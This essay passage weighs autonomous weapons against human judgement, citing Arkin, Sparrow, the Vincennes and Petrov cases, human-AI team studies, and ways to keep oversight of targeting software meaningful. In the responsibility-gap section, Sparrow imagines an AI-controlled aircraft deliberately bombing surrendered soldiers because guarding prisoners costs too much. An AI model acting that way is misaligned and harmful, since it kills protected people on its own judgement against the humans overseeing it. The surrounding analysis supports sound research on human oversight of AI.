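The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known version of this argument in his 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He thinks machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. He cites a 2006 report by the Surgeon General's Office on American troops in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking somebody.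 Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

A machine feels no anger, has no friends to avenge and doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a speeding car because waiting could be fatal, whereas an army can risk losing a robot by having it wait to see who is inside. Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors and to combine information from many sources faster than a person can. They could report abuses by the soldiers beside them. In the same survey, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

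Some attacks also happen too fast for people to respond. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow supports a ban on autonomous weapons but accepts that survival in modern combat, especially in the air, may depend on decisions made within seconds. Letting a machine decide when to fire is easiest to defend for the guns that protect ships from missiles, since a missile has nobody on board.

Arkin's point about self-protection is hard to dispute, and it would hold even for a fairly simple machine. His evidence of misconduct is less relevant to current uses of military AI, because it comes from troops who met civilians face to face, not from targeting staff. Several of the advantages he describes also don't require a machine to decide when to fire. Software can combine sensor data or record abuses while a person makes that decision.

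Arkin also lists motives for killing civilians in war, including genocide, revenge and the belief that it helps win the war. He says such thinking is alien to AI. But a commander with these motives can choose the targets, and the machine would attack them without anger or hesitation. Human soldiers sometimes intervene to stop such killing, as Hugh Thompson did at My Lai.

### What happened on the USS *Vincennes*

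Arkin's example of human failure under stress is the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

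An operator sent the aircraft an electronic query and briefly saw a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He had left the query pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14. One officer jumped up and said it was possibly a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. Shortly before the captain fired, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, but the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing the whole time. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

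The investigators thought the crew might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, a process the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". They concluded that a captain who had relied only on the system's data "might not have engaged".

The case shows that frightened people can misread correct data, but it is weaker evidence for letting the machine decide. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the investigation as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and had never been advertised as able to. It recorded height, speed and course, and Crowe saw nothing in the sensor data that clearly ruled out an F-14. The aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe doubted that the false report of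 a descent had been decisive. A program set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would have shot it down too.

The captain of another American ship, the USS *Sides*, correctly decided that the same aircraft was no threat, based on its course, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and past experience. The *Sides* was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

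Better displays might have helped the *Vincennes* crew. The main screen did not show altitude, and Crowe recommended that it show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, explores whether the crew mixed up the computer's track numbers for the airliner and another aircraft. If so, they may have read out accurate figures for the wrong plane.

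More deference to the machine might have saved the airliner, but too much deference contributed to the deaths of a British Tornado's crew in 2003, when Patriot operators trusted their system and shot the aircraft down.

### Does human review improve a machine's decisions?

Civilian governments often require a person to check what an algorithm recommends. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

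Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. Officials can satisfy the first kind of policy by rubber-stamping a recommendation. Discretion doesn't guarantee better results either. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In one exception Green cites, child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

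Green concludes that oversight rules can do harm, because they make a bad algorithm look safe and shift the blame to the official who approved its output. But he doesn't want to leave the decision to the algorithm. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. Adding a reviewer does not justify adopting an algorithm that is too unreliable to use alone. Armed forces would find it difficult to win public approval because they keep their targeting software secret, but they could still test whether their reviewers catch errors.

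The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary:

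*g* = (average with person and AI − average of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.23). Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was the better of the two (*g* = −0.54), while adding AI raised it when the person was better (*g* = 0.46).

A study that they cite shows both patterns with the same screen layout:

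| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, armed forces have a practical reason to maintain their analysts' skills, because unskilled reviewers may do more harm than good.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as an officer does when approving a target. But "the better of the two" is a demanding comparison, because an armed force may not know in advance which is better.

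Later studies broadly support the finding, with some exceptions. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022–23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who also wrote the 2024 analysis, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and checked samples of the agents' work. The resulting paper, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), drew on 420 papers and again found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison.

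Other work has found gains from combining human and AI judgement. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly alone, and those working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than groups of only people or only models. People and the models tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out.

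*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but cautions that this doesn't prove dividing the work was the cause. Together, these results weaken the case for having a person approve everything the software proposes. But none of this evidence comes from war, so it doesn't show that removing people would make targeting safer.

### Objections that better machines could remove

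Many objections to Arkin concern what machines can't do. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow points out that a weapon that attacks armed men has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Recognising weapons isn't enough, because in some places civilians carry guns as a matter of male honour, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. A badly wounded soldier is no longer a lawful target but may look just like one lying in ambush. Judging proportionality is harder still, since the value of destroying a bridge depends on what the enemy will do next and whether there will be another chance to attack it.

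Sparrow thought such judgements would require human-level intelligence. He was writing before AI models could describe a photograph and discuss what the people in it were probably doing, so his doubts about machines in general are out of date. They still apply to a small munition with a cheap camera, which an enemy will also try to deceive. But engineers can work on all these problems, and tests could measure how often a weapon mistakes the wounded for fighters.

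In the preprint of *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow says that using autonomous weapons against infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but he accepts that none of these problems rules out limited uses against particular kinds of target. Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes should therefore accept one that makes fewer mistakes than people do.

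### The same error in a thousand weapons

A weapon that is better on average can still be more dangerous on its worst day. Suppose an armed force makes 1,000 targeting decisions a day, of which 1 per cent are wrong on average. If 1,000 officers each make one decision and their mistakes are unrelated, about ten decisions will be wrong on a typical day, and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose instead that 1,000 weapons run the same program, which gets every decision right on 99 days out of 100 and every decision wrong on the other day. The average is still ten mistakes a day, but all 1,000 happen on the same day.

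Real faults are rarely that complete, and if the attacks were slow enough, somebody would probably stop them before the thousandth. People also share mistakes. Patriot crews had the same poor training, and everyone who reviewed the school in Minab relied on the same outdated record. One correction can fix every copy of a program, while retraining crews takes years. Better engineering can make shared faults rarer, but any that remain can affect every weapon running the same program.

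Stanislav Petrov's response to a false alarm in 1983 is the classic example of a person stopping such a fault. The alarm came three weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*). In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Radar operators told him they had seen no missiles, but his instructions were to rely on the computer. He became suspicious because the alert was so clear. A real target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that this one could have passed them all. He reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds that he was right at only 50–50.

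A better program could have compared the satellite data with the radar, so improving the machines would address part of the problem in this case. It is harder to program a machine to allow for the possibility that the whole system has failed in a way its designers did not foresee. Petrov also considered the consequences of a mistake as well as the odds, which he put at 50–50. Reporting an attack that wasn't happening could have started a nuclear war. A machine could take those consequences into account too, but only if someone had specified beforehand how much each kind of mistake mattered.

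However, Petrov's story is a weak basis for a general rule. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues would have reported the alarm as genuine. People also tell the story because he was right. If an officer had dismissed a genuine warning, the case would support giving human judgement a smaller role.

### Who answers for what the machine does?

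Some objections would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues as follows:

1. A war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
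2. The programmers are not responsible, because they built a machine that makes its own choices and could not predict this one.
3. Holding the commander responsible would mean blaming a person for something they could not control.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

This problem became known as the responsibility gap. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's paper the classic statement of it. Human Rights Watch reaches a similar conclusion about legal liability. It argues that commanders would rarely be directly liable unless they specifically intended to misuse the weapon, and that punishing programmers or manufacturers would usually be unreasonable.

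Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that a weapon is a tool because it deserves neither praise nor blame, and that ordinary moral thinking about war is enough to determine who is to blame for a wrongful killing. This is convincing for weapons like the Harpy, which have no aims of their own. A commander who sends one over an area where civilian radars might match its profile has taken a risk and can be held responsible for it. The argument is less convincing for Sparrow's aircraft, which learns from experience and acts on its own "desires" and "beliefs". Progress in AI may therefore widen the responsibility gap even as it reduces the number of mistakes. A rule that makes a named commander answer for whatever the weapon does, along the lines of the tracing condition, could narrow the gap. Sparrow would object that this is unfair to the commander, but the commander could refuse to use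 a weapon that nobody can predict.

Human control doesn't guarantee accountability either. People made every important decision on the *Vincennes*, but no one in the Navy faced discipline for the 290 deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Investigators were able to consider whether the captain had acted reasonably, and they decided that he had. Sparrow's argument requires only that someone could be held responsible, but that possibility may have made little difference to the passengers' families.

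### Human dignity

Greater accuracy would not answer two related objections to autonomous weapons. The first, the argument from dignity, is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it chooses the right target. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow writes that people owe their enemies at least that somebody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that to do less is to treat them "like vermin". The second objection, in *Autonomous Killer Drones*, is based on the principle that only those capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices.

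One reply is that war already kills people whom nobody has considered as individuals. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. Sparrow partly accepts this comparison, and condemns anti-personnel mines for the same reason. But the gunner has at least decided to attack that trench. An officer who approves a name as a target after 20 seconds has also made a decision, but it seems to show little respect for the person named.

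It is harder to say how many lives dignity is worth. Suppose that human crews would kill ten civilians in a campaign and machines would kill six. Anyone who rejects the machines on principle accepts four more deaths, and those four people would probably rather live. Someone who would reject the machines if that meant four more deaths, but not if it meant 400, is treating dignity as one consideration among several. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow admits that the theoretical basis for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed, though he still finds it strong enough to justify a ban. The dignity argument has little force against a gun that shoots down missiles, because the gun doesn't target people.

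### What the public accepts

In January 2026, before the war against Iran, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). The countries were Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

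Of the six military uses of AI, a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least acceptable in every country. Its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The other five uses included finding targets for air strikes and suggesting attacks during combat.

People who thought AI benefits society were much more likely to support its military use. People with hawkish views were also more likely to support it, though by a smaller margin. Those who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept the fully autonomous system, but about as willing as others to accept military AI in general. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have the technology because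 they consider it dangerous.

The survey probably understates opposition to autonomous weapons, as the researchers acknowledge, because it described a defensive system. It also mentioned only "enemy units", not civilians nearby. Of the three lethal uses, people were most willing to accept software that finds targets for air strikes, but the question did not mention whether anyone would check those targets or how long the check would take.

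## What keeps human judgement in use and in practice?

Whether a person checking the software catches its mistakes depends partly on things an armed force can change, such as how much ground a weapon may search, what officers see before they decide and how often they judge a target unaided. The UN drafts name several such measures, mostly as recommendations. Armed forces have long limited where and when their weapons operate, but researchers have tested most of the other measures only on civilians.

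### Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks

Limits set in advance reduce the number of civilian objects that a weapon can come across and mistake for a target. As an invented illustration, an anti-tank weapon circles over farmland and attacks whatever fits its target profile. The expected number of wrong engagements is at most

min(*N*, *c* × *A* × *T* × *f*)

Here *N* is the number of attacks the weapon may make, *c* is the number of civilian objects that appear per square kilometre per hour, *A* is the area in square kilometres, *T* is the time in hours, and *f* is the chance that the weapon mistakes a civilian object for a target.

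If a weapon comes across two civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour and wrongly attacks 1 per cent of them, searching 4 square kilometres for half an hour leads to an expected 2 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.04 wrong attacks, or one every 25 missions on average. If it searches 100 square kilometres for six hours, it comes across 1,200 civilian vehicles and the expected number rises to 12. A cap of two attacks per mission would limit wrong attacks to two at most.

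The cap limits the damage but doesn't make any single attack more likely to hit a real target. If the large area held three tanks and the weapon recognised all of them, 12 of the 15 expected matches would be false. In the small area, three tanks would make up nearly all the matches. A cap is therefore most useful as a backup safeguard or, as Norway suggested, as the point at which people have to reauthorise the weapon.

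Limits on the type of target reduce *f*, because a lorry looks more like an armoured carrier than like a warship. Limits on place mainly reduce *c*. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire by itself, does so only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, want similar rules for armed ground robots, which an army might allow on open battlefields but not in cities. They accept that some weapons would be unacceptable in every setting, which amounts to a ban.

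Tight limits let some targets escape, and an army needs better intelligence to place a small search area. The formula also depends on estimates that can be badly wrong. A false-match rate of 1 per cent on a test range might be 10 per cent in fog. If refugees start using a road through the small area and *c* rises from 2 to 200, the expected number of wrong engagements goes from 0.04 to 4. A short time limit helps because somebody has to look at the area again before the next mission.

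None of this helps an officer who approves houses that software has nominated as targets. The nearest equivalent would be a minimum time for each review. If ten reviewers work eight hours a day and every target gets at least 15 minutes of one reviewer's time, the headquarters can approve no more than 320 targets a day, however many the software suggests.

### Writing the decision down beforehand

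Somebody has to choose these limits with care. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt, in a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows a procedure from medicine. Patients write advance care directives to record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would write an advance control directive to record what a machine may do when it acts too fast for people to follow or is out of contact.

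The commander would first work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down a fast system, such as a defence against cyberattacks, until people could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater drone watching an empty sea. A signed directive would then describe the machine's abilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is approved for, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the machine must keep. During the mission, the machine would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and act within the directive's limits.

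This would give investigators a document to compare with the machine's records, and give commanders practice at judging difficult cases slowly. Drawing on medical consent, Devitt adds that a commander who signs based on partial or misleading information has not really decided, and so is not morally responsible in the way the directive assumes.

Devitt makes a proposal but does not report a trial of it, and admits that the medical model has a poor record. Plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes faster than the plan. Devitt replies that an army can restrict a machine to a few functions and that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind. That is reassuring for a torpedo sent to disable a ship, one of Devitt's less controversial examples, but much less so when the target is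 a soldier who may surrender. The directive would have to foresee the surrender, and the machine would have to recognise it.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Deciding in advance gives people more time to think but less information about the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend settling as much as possible beforehand while still allowing late changes. They describe "team design patterns", which are reusable ways of dividing a task, and illustrate them with a surveillance drone that might intrude on civilians' privacy. A person can decide before the flight that the drone must not fly low over civilians. Or a person can watch the video and take over when civilians appear, or the drone can detect them and hand the decision to a person.

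Each of these patterns can fail. A rule made before the flight may not suit what the drone finds. A person who takes over suddenly has to act without a feel for what has been happening, a problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants. If the drone is supposed to detect the civilians and misses them, nobody gets an alert, and staff may wrongly assume that none are present, much as others reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence about Minab.

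Van Diggelen and colleagues invited eight soldiers to a virtual-reality exercise with unarmed robot dogs, set after an explosion in a block of flats. Some soldiers said control mattered but should not mean having to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. This is one of the few studies of such measures to involve soldiers, but it collected their opinions rather than comparing the patterns or counting mistakes.

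### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

For an officer who reviews one target at a time, the easiest remedy may be to hide the AI's label until the officer has looked at the picture and recorded an answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts automatic acceptance. Other versions have people wait before seeing the AI's output, or say why it might be wrong.

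*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three forcing designs with simple explanations of the AI's advice in an experiment with 199 participants. Forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing also made people rely less on the AI when it was right.

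Forcing measures don't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. None of the three forcing measures reduced the bias from AI recommendations. Forming a view before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes time, and an officer with 20 seconds for each target would have little chance to do it.

People may also defend an answer once they have given it. The West Point cadets, who always judged first, mostly kept to their answers even when the advice was right. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. If an officer and the software both mistake a school for a depot, their agreement will make the officer more confident in the mistake.

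### What the screen should show

A screen can also warn officers when to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI, who were given six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. About half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green signal for each case, based on the average rating of three language models from different families.

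Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the signals. The signals work only if the other models detect the error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, cites evidence that the mistakes of different language models are becoming more alike as the models improve. Showing a green light for a wrong target could be worse than showing no signal.

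The closest evidence suggests that showing the options the software rejected may not solve the problem of narrowed choices. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press report on a 2026 study, says that radiologists diagnosed best when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. When it listed alternative diagnoses instead, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A list may look thorough even if the right answer isn't on it. No published trial appears to have tested whether a list of rejected targets helps targeting staff.

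Explanations are probably more useful when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. By that logic, two dated satellite pictures side by side, with a new playground marked, should help more than a paragraph about why a building is probably a depot.

Better displays can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that showed an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. All these experiments involved civilians, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the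 task, the interface and people's accountability. Armed forces would therefore need to test a display on their own staff.

### A second reviewer

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI each judge a case alone. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. They applied this rule to over 41,000 existing human judgements from ten civilian tasks, such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The rule gave the right answer 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice, and it needed a second person in about a fifth to a half of cases.

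The rule gained about 10 points when the AI was right and lost about 12 when it was wrong. It gained overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. That dependence on the AI's accuracy is a reason for caution in targeting, where a nomination by the software is in effect a vote to strike. The second reviewer would see only the targets the first had rejected, and could put them back on the list.

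The careful reviewer from the earlier invented example rejects 60 per cent of wrong targets and 5 per cent of right ones. With 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, and two such reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated, the results would be:

| Rule | Wrong targets approved | Right targets rejected | Second reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 45 | 0 |
| Second reviewer breaks ties | 64 | 2 | 105 |
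| Both reviewers must approve | 16 | 88 | 895 |

Tie-breaking makes the fewest mistakes overall, 66 compared with 85 for a single reviewer and 104 when both must approve, but it also approves the largest number of wrong targets. An army that cares more about civilians than about missed opportunities should require both reviewers to approve, although this takes more than eight times as many second reviews as tie-breaking. To limit the extra work, the army could require both approvals only for targets near homes, schools and clinics.

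### Practice without the machine

These procedures help only if officers can still judge a target. The simplest way to maintain that skill is to have them do some of the work unaided, as airline pilots can when they switch off the autopilot in good weather. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied were weaker at navigating and diagnosing faults than at flying by hand, so analysts should practise the reasoning their work requires, for instance by comparing old and new pictures of a site and explaining what has changed.

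Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. Either that was too little practice or the fall had another cause.

When doctors work without AI to keep in practice, their patients can miss out on its benefits. Armed forces can avoid this problem by practising on old cases with known answers. Ten cases a week at six minutes each would take an hour.

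Newcomers need to try a task before they see the machine's answer. The Turkish pupils similarly did better with a tutor that gave hints than with a chatbot that gave solutions. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked them again and rated how much it had influenced them. Their second rankings were more accurate. The exercise didn't test whether they learned more, but it gave teachers a record of what each student could do alone. A staff college could get the same kind of record by asking a captain for an unaided first draft.

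### Planted errors

Airports have a well-developed way of keeping security officers alert for threats they almost never see. Software inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. When an officer presses the button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the officer examines the image of the bag again without it. Officers therefore see threats more often and get feedback, and the system records how many planted items they catch. In the European Union, officers who catch too few have to do extra training.

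*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. Officers' scores on these images predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted images measure a skill that matters at work. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one image in six, but these had only a small effect on detection.

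It took about 100 planted images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. Reliability should be higher, ideally above 0.9, if a score has consequences for somebody's job. Buser and colleagues predict it with the formula

*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

where *r*₁ is the reliability of the original test and *r*₂ that of a test *k* times as long. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many images, or about 390. If a targeting officer reviews 50 nominations a day and 3 per cent are planted, it would take about 67 working days to collect 100 results and around 260 to collect 390. Armed forces could judge a whole team much sooner than any one officer.

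A targeting headquarters could plant a nomination that labels a known school as a depot. It should also plant cases in which the software raises no alarm about an outdated record, because officers can miss those too. Planting false targets is far more dangerous than planting test items at an airport, because one that reached the strike list could get people killed. The software would have to block planted targets whatever the officer decided, or the headquarters could use a separate practice queue. Officers might recognise that queue, though, and treat it more carefully than real work. Officers who expect planted cases may also reject more genuine targets.

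The airport results may not carry over completely. The X-ray machines in the study had no automatic explosive detection, so officers were searching for threats themselves rather than deciding whether to contradict a machine's answer.

### Wargames in which the AI is wrong

Planted errors can also test whether a team notices flaws in its plans. Donovan accidentally gave a team a flawed plan at the US Army War College, but organisers could do this on purpose. The plan might need more fuel than the team has, or an intelligence summary might leave out the only report of a clinic. Afterwards, the players could work out who noticed the problem and why the others did not. Devitt likewise wants commanders to train with such systems in war games that assess their decisions.

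There is some indirect evidence that practice with a faulty AI helps people catch its errors. Shaw and Nave's participants caught more of a chatbot's errors when they received feedback and payment for accuracy. The Army also began to train Patriot crews on false tracks, but their training overall stayed short, so their later mistakes in tests are weak evidence of how well such practice works. No published trial appears to have tested whether wargames with a faulty AI improve officers' later decisions.

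If the AI fails in every exercise, players will learn to ignore it. The cadets' results suggest this is a serious risk, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that too much trust and too little may need different remedies. Organisers should therefore include cases where the AI is right and people's obvious reading of the situation is wrong. For example, a crew that expects an attack could receive correct data showing that an approaching aircraft is climbing, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

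### How to tell whether control is real

The rate at which reviewers overrule the system is the easiest measure to collect, but it means little without the system's error rate. Rejecting 2 per cent of nominations may be sensible if 2 per cent are wrong, but careless if 10 per cent are. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes recording the reasons for each rejection and the time each review took, and reading individual cases closely alongside the figures. The account of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes the risks that human intervention creates, so a fair test would also count the correct nominations that reviewers rejected.

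A better test asks whether reviewers change their minds at the right times. It requires a record of what they thought before they saw the machine's answer, which is another reason to have them judge first. Berger and colleagues compare two figures from cases in which the person and the AI disagreed: *H*, the share of right advice that people accepted, and *F*, the share of wrong advice that they accepted. Their ability to tell the two apart is

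*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A score of 0 means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often.

Across the ten civilian datasets, people accepted 34 per cent of the right advice and 20 per cent of the wrong advice, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.4. Suppose a safety campaign made them more suspicious, and the figures fell to 20 and 10 per cent. Halving the wrong advice they accepted could look like a success, but *d*′ would still be about 0.4, which means they would be accepting less advice overall without having become better at recognising mistakes.

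Planted errors show how many mistakes reviewers catch, but perhaps not the mistakes that the software really makes. Ghanem offers a measure for pairs of programs, or a program and a person, that could deal with this:

*ρ* = share of the software's own errors that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses

If officers miss 30 per cent of planted errors but 60 per cent of the software's own, *ρ* is 2. The officers are then failing on the same cases as the software, either because those cases are hard for everyone or because the label has influenced them. To find the software's own errors, a separate team would have to examine a random sample of nominations thoroughly, including ones that officers approved. That takes time and experienced analysts, the staff a headquarters is most likely to have cut.

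Officers who score well on these tests may still be unable to work without the software, so they also need an occasional test with it off. A force also shouldn't rely on asking officers whether they feel in control. Van Diggelen and colleagues measure that feeling, but they also measure whether people had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later considered the team's decisions ethical. A headquarters also needs to know what happens after an officer says no. If commanders reverse most refusals without looking at new evidence, or refusals count against officers at promotion, better skills and displays will do little to change which targets the force attacks.
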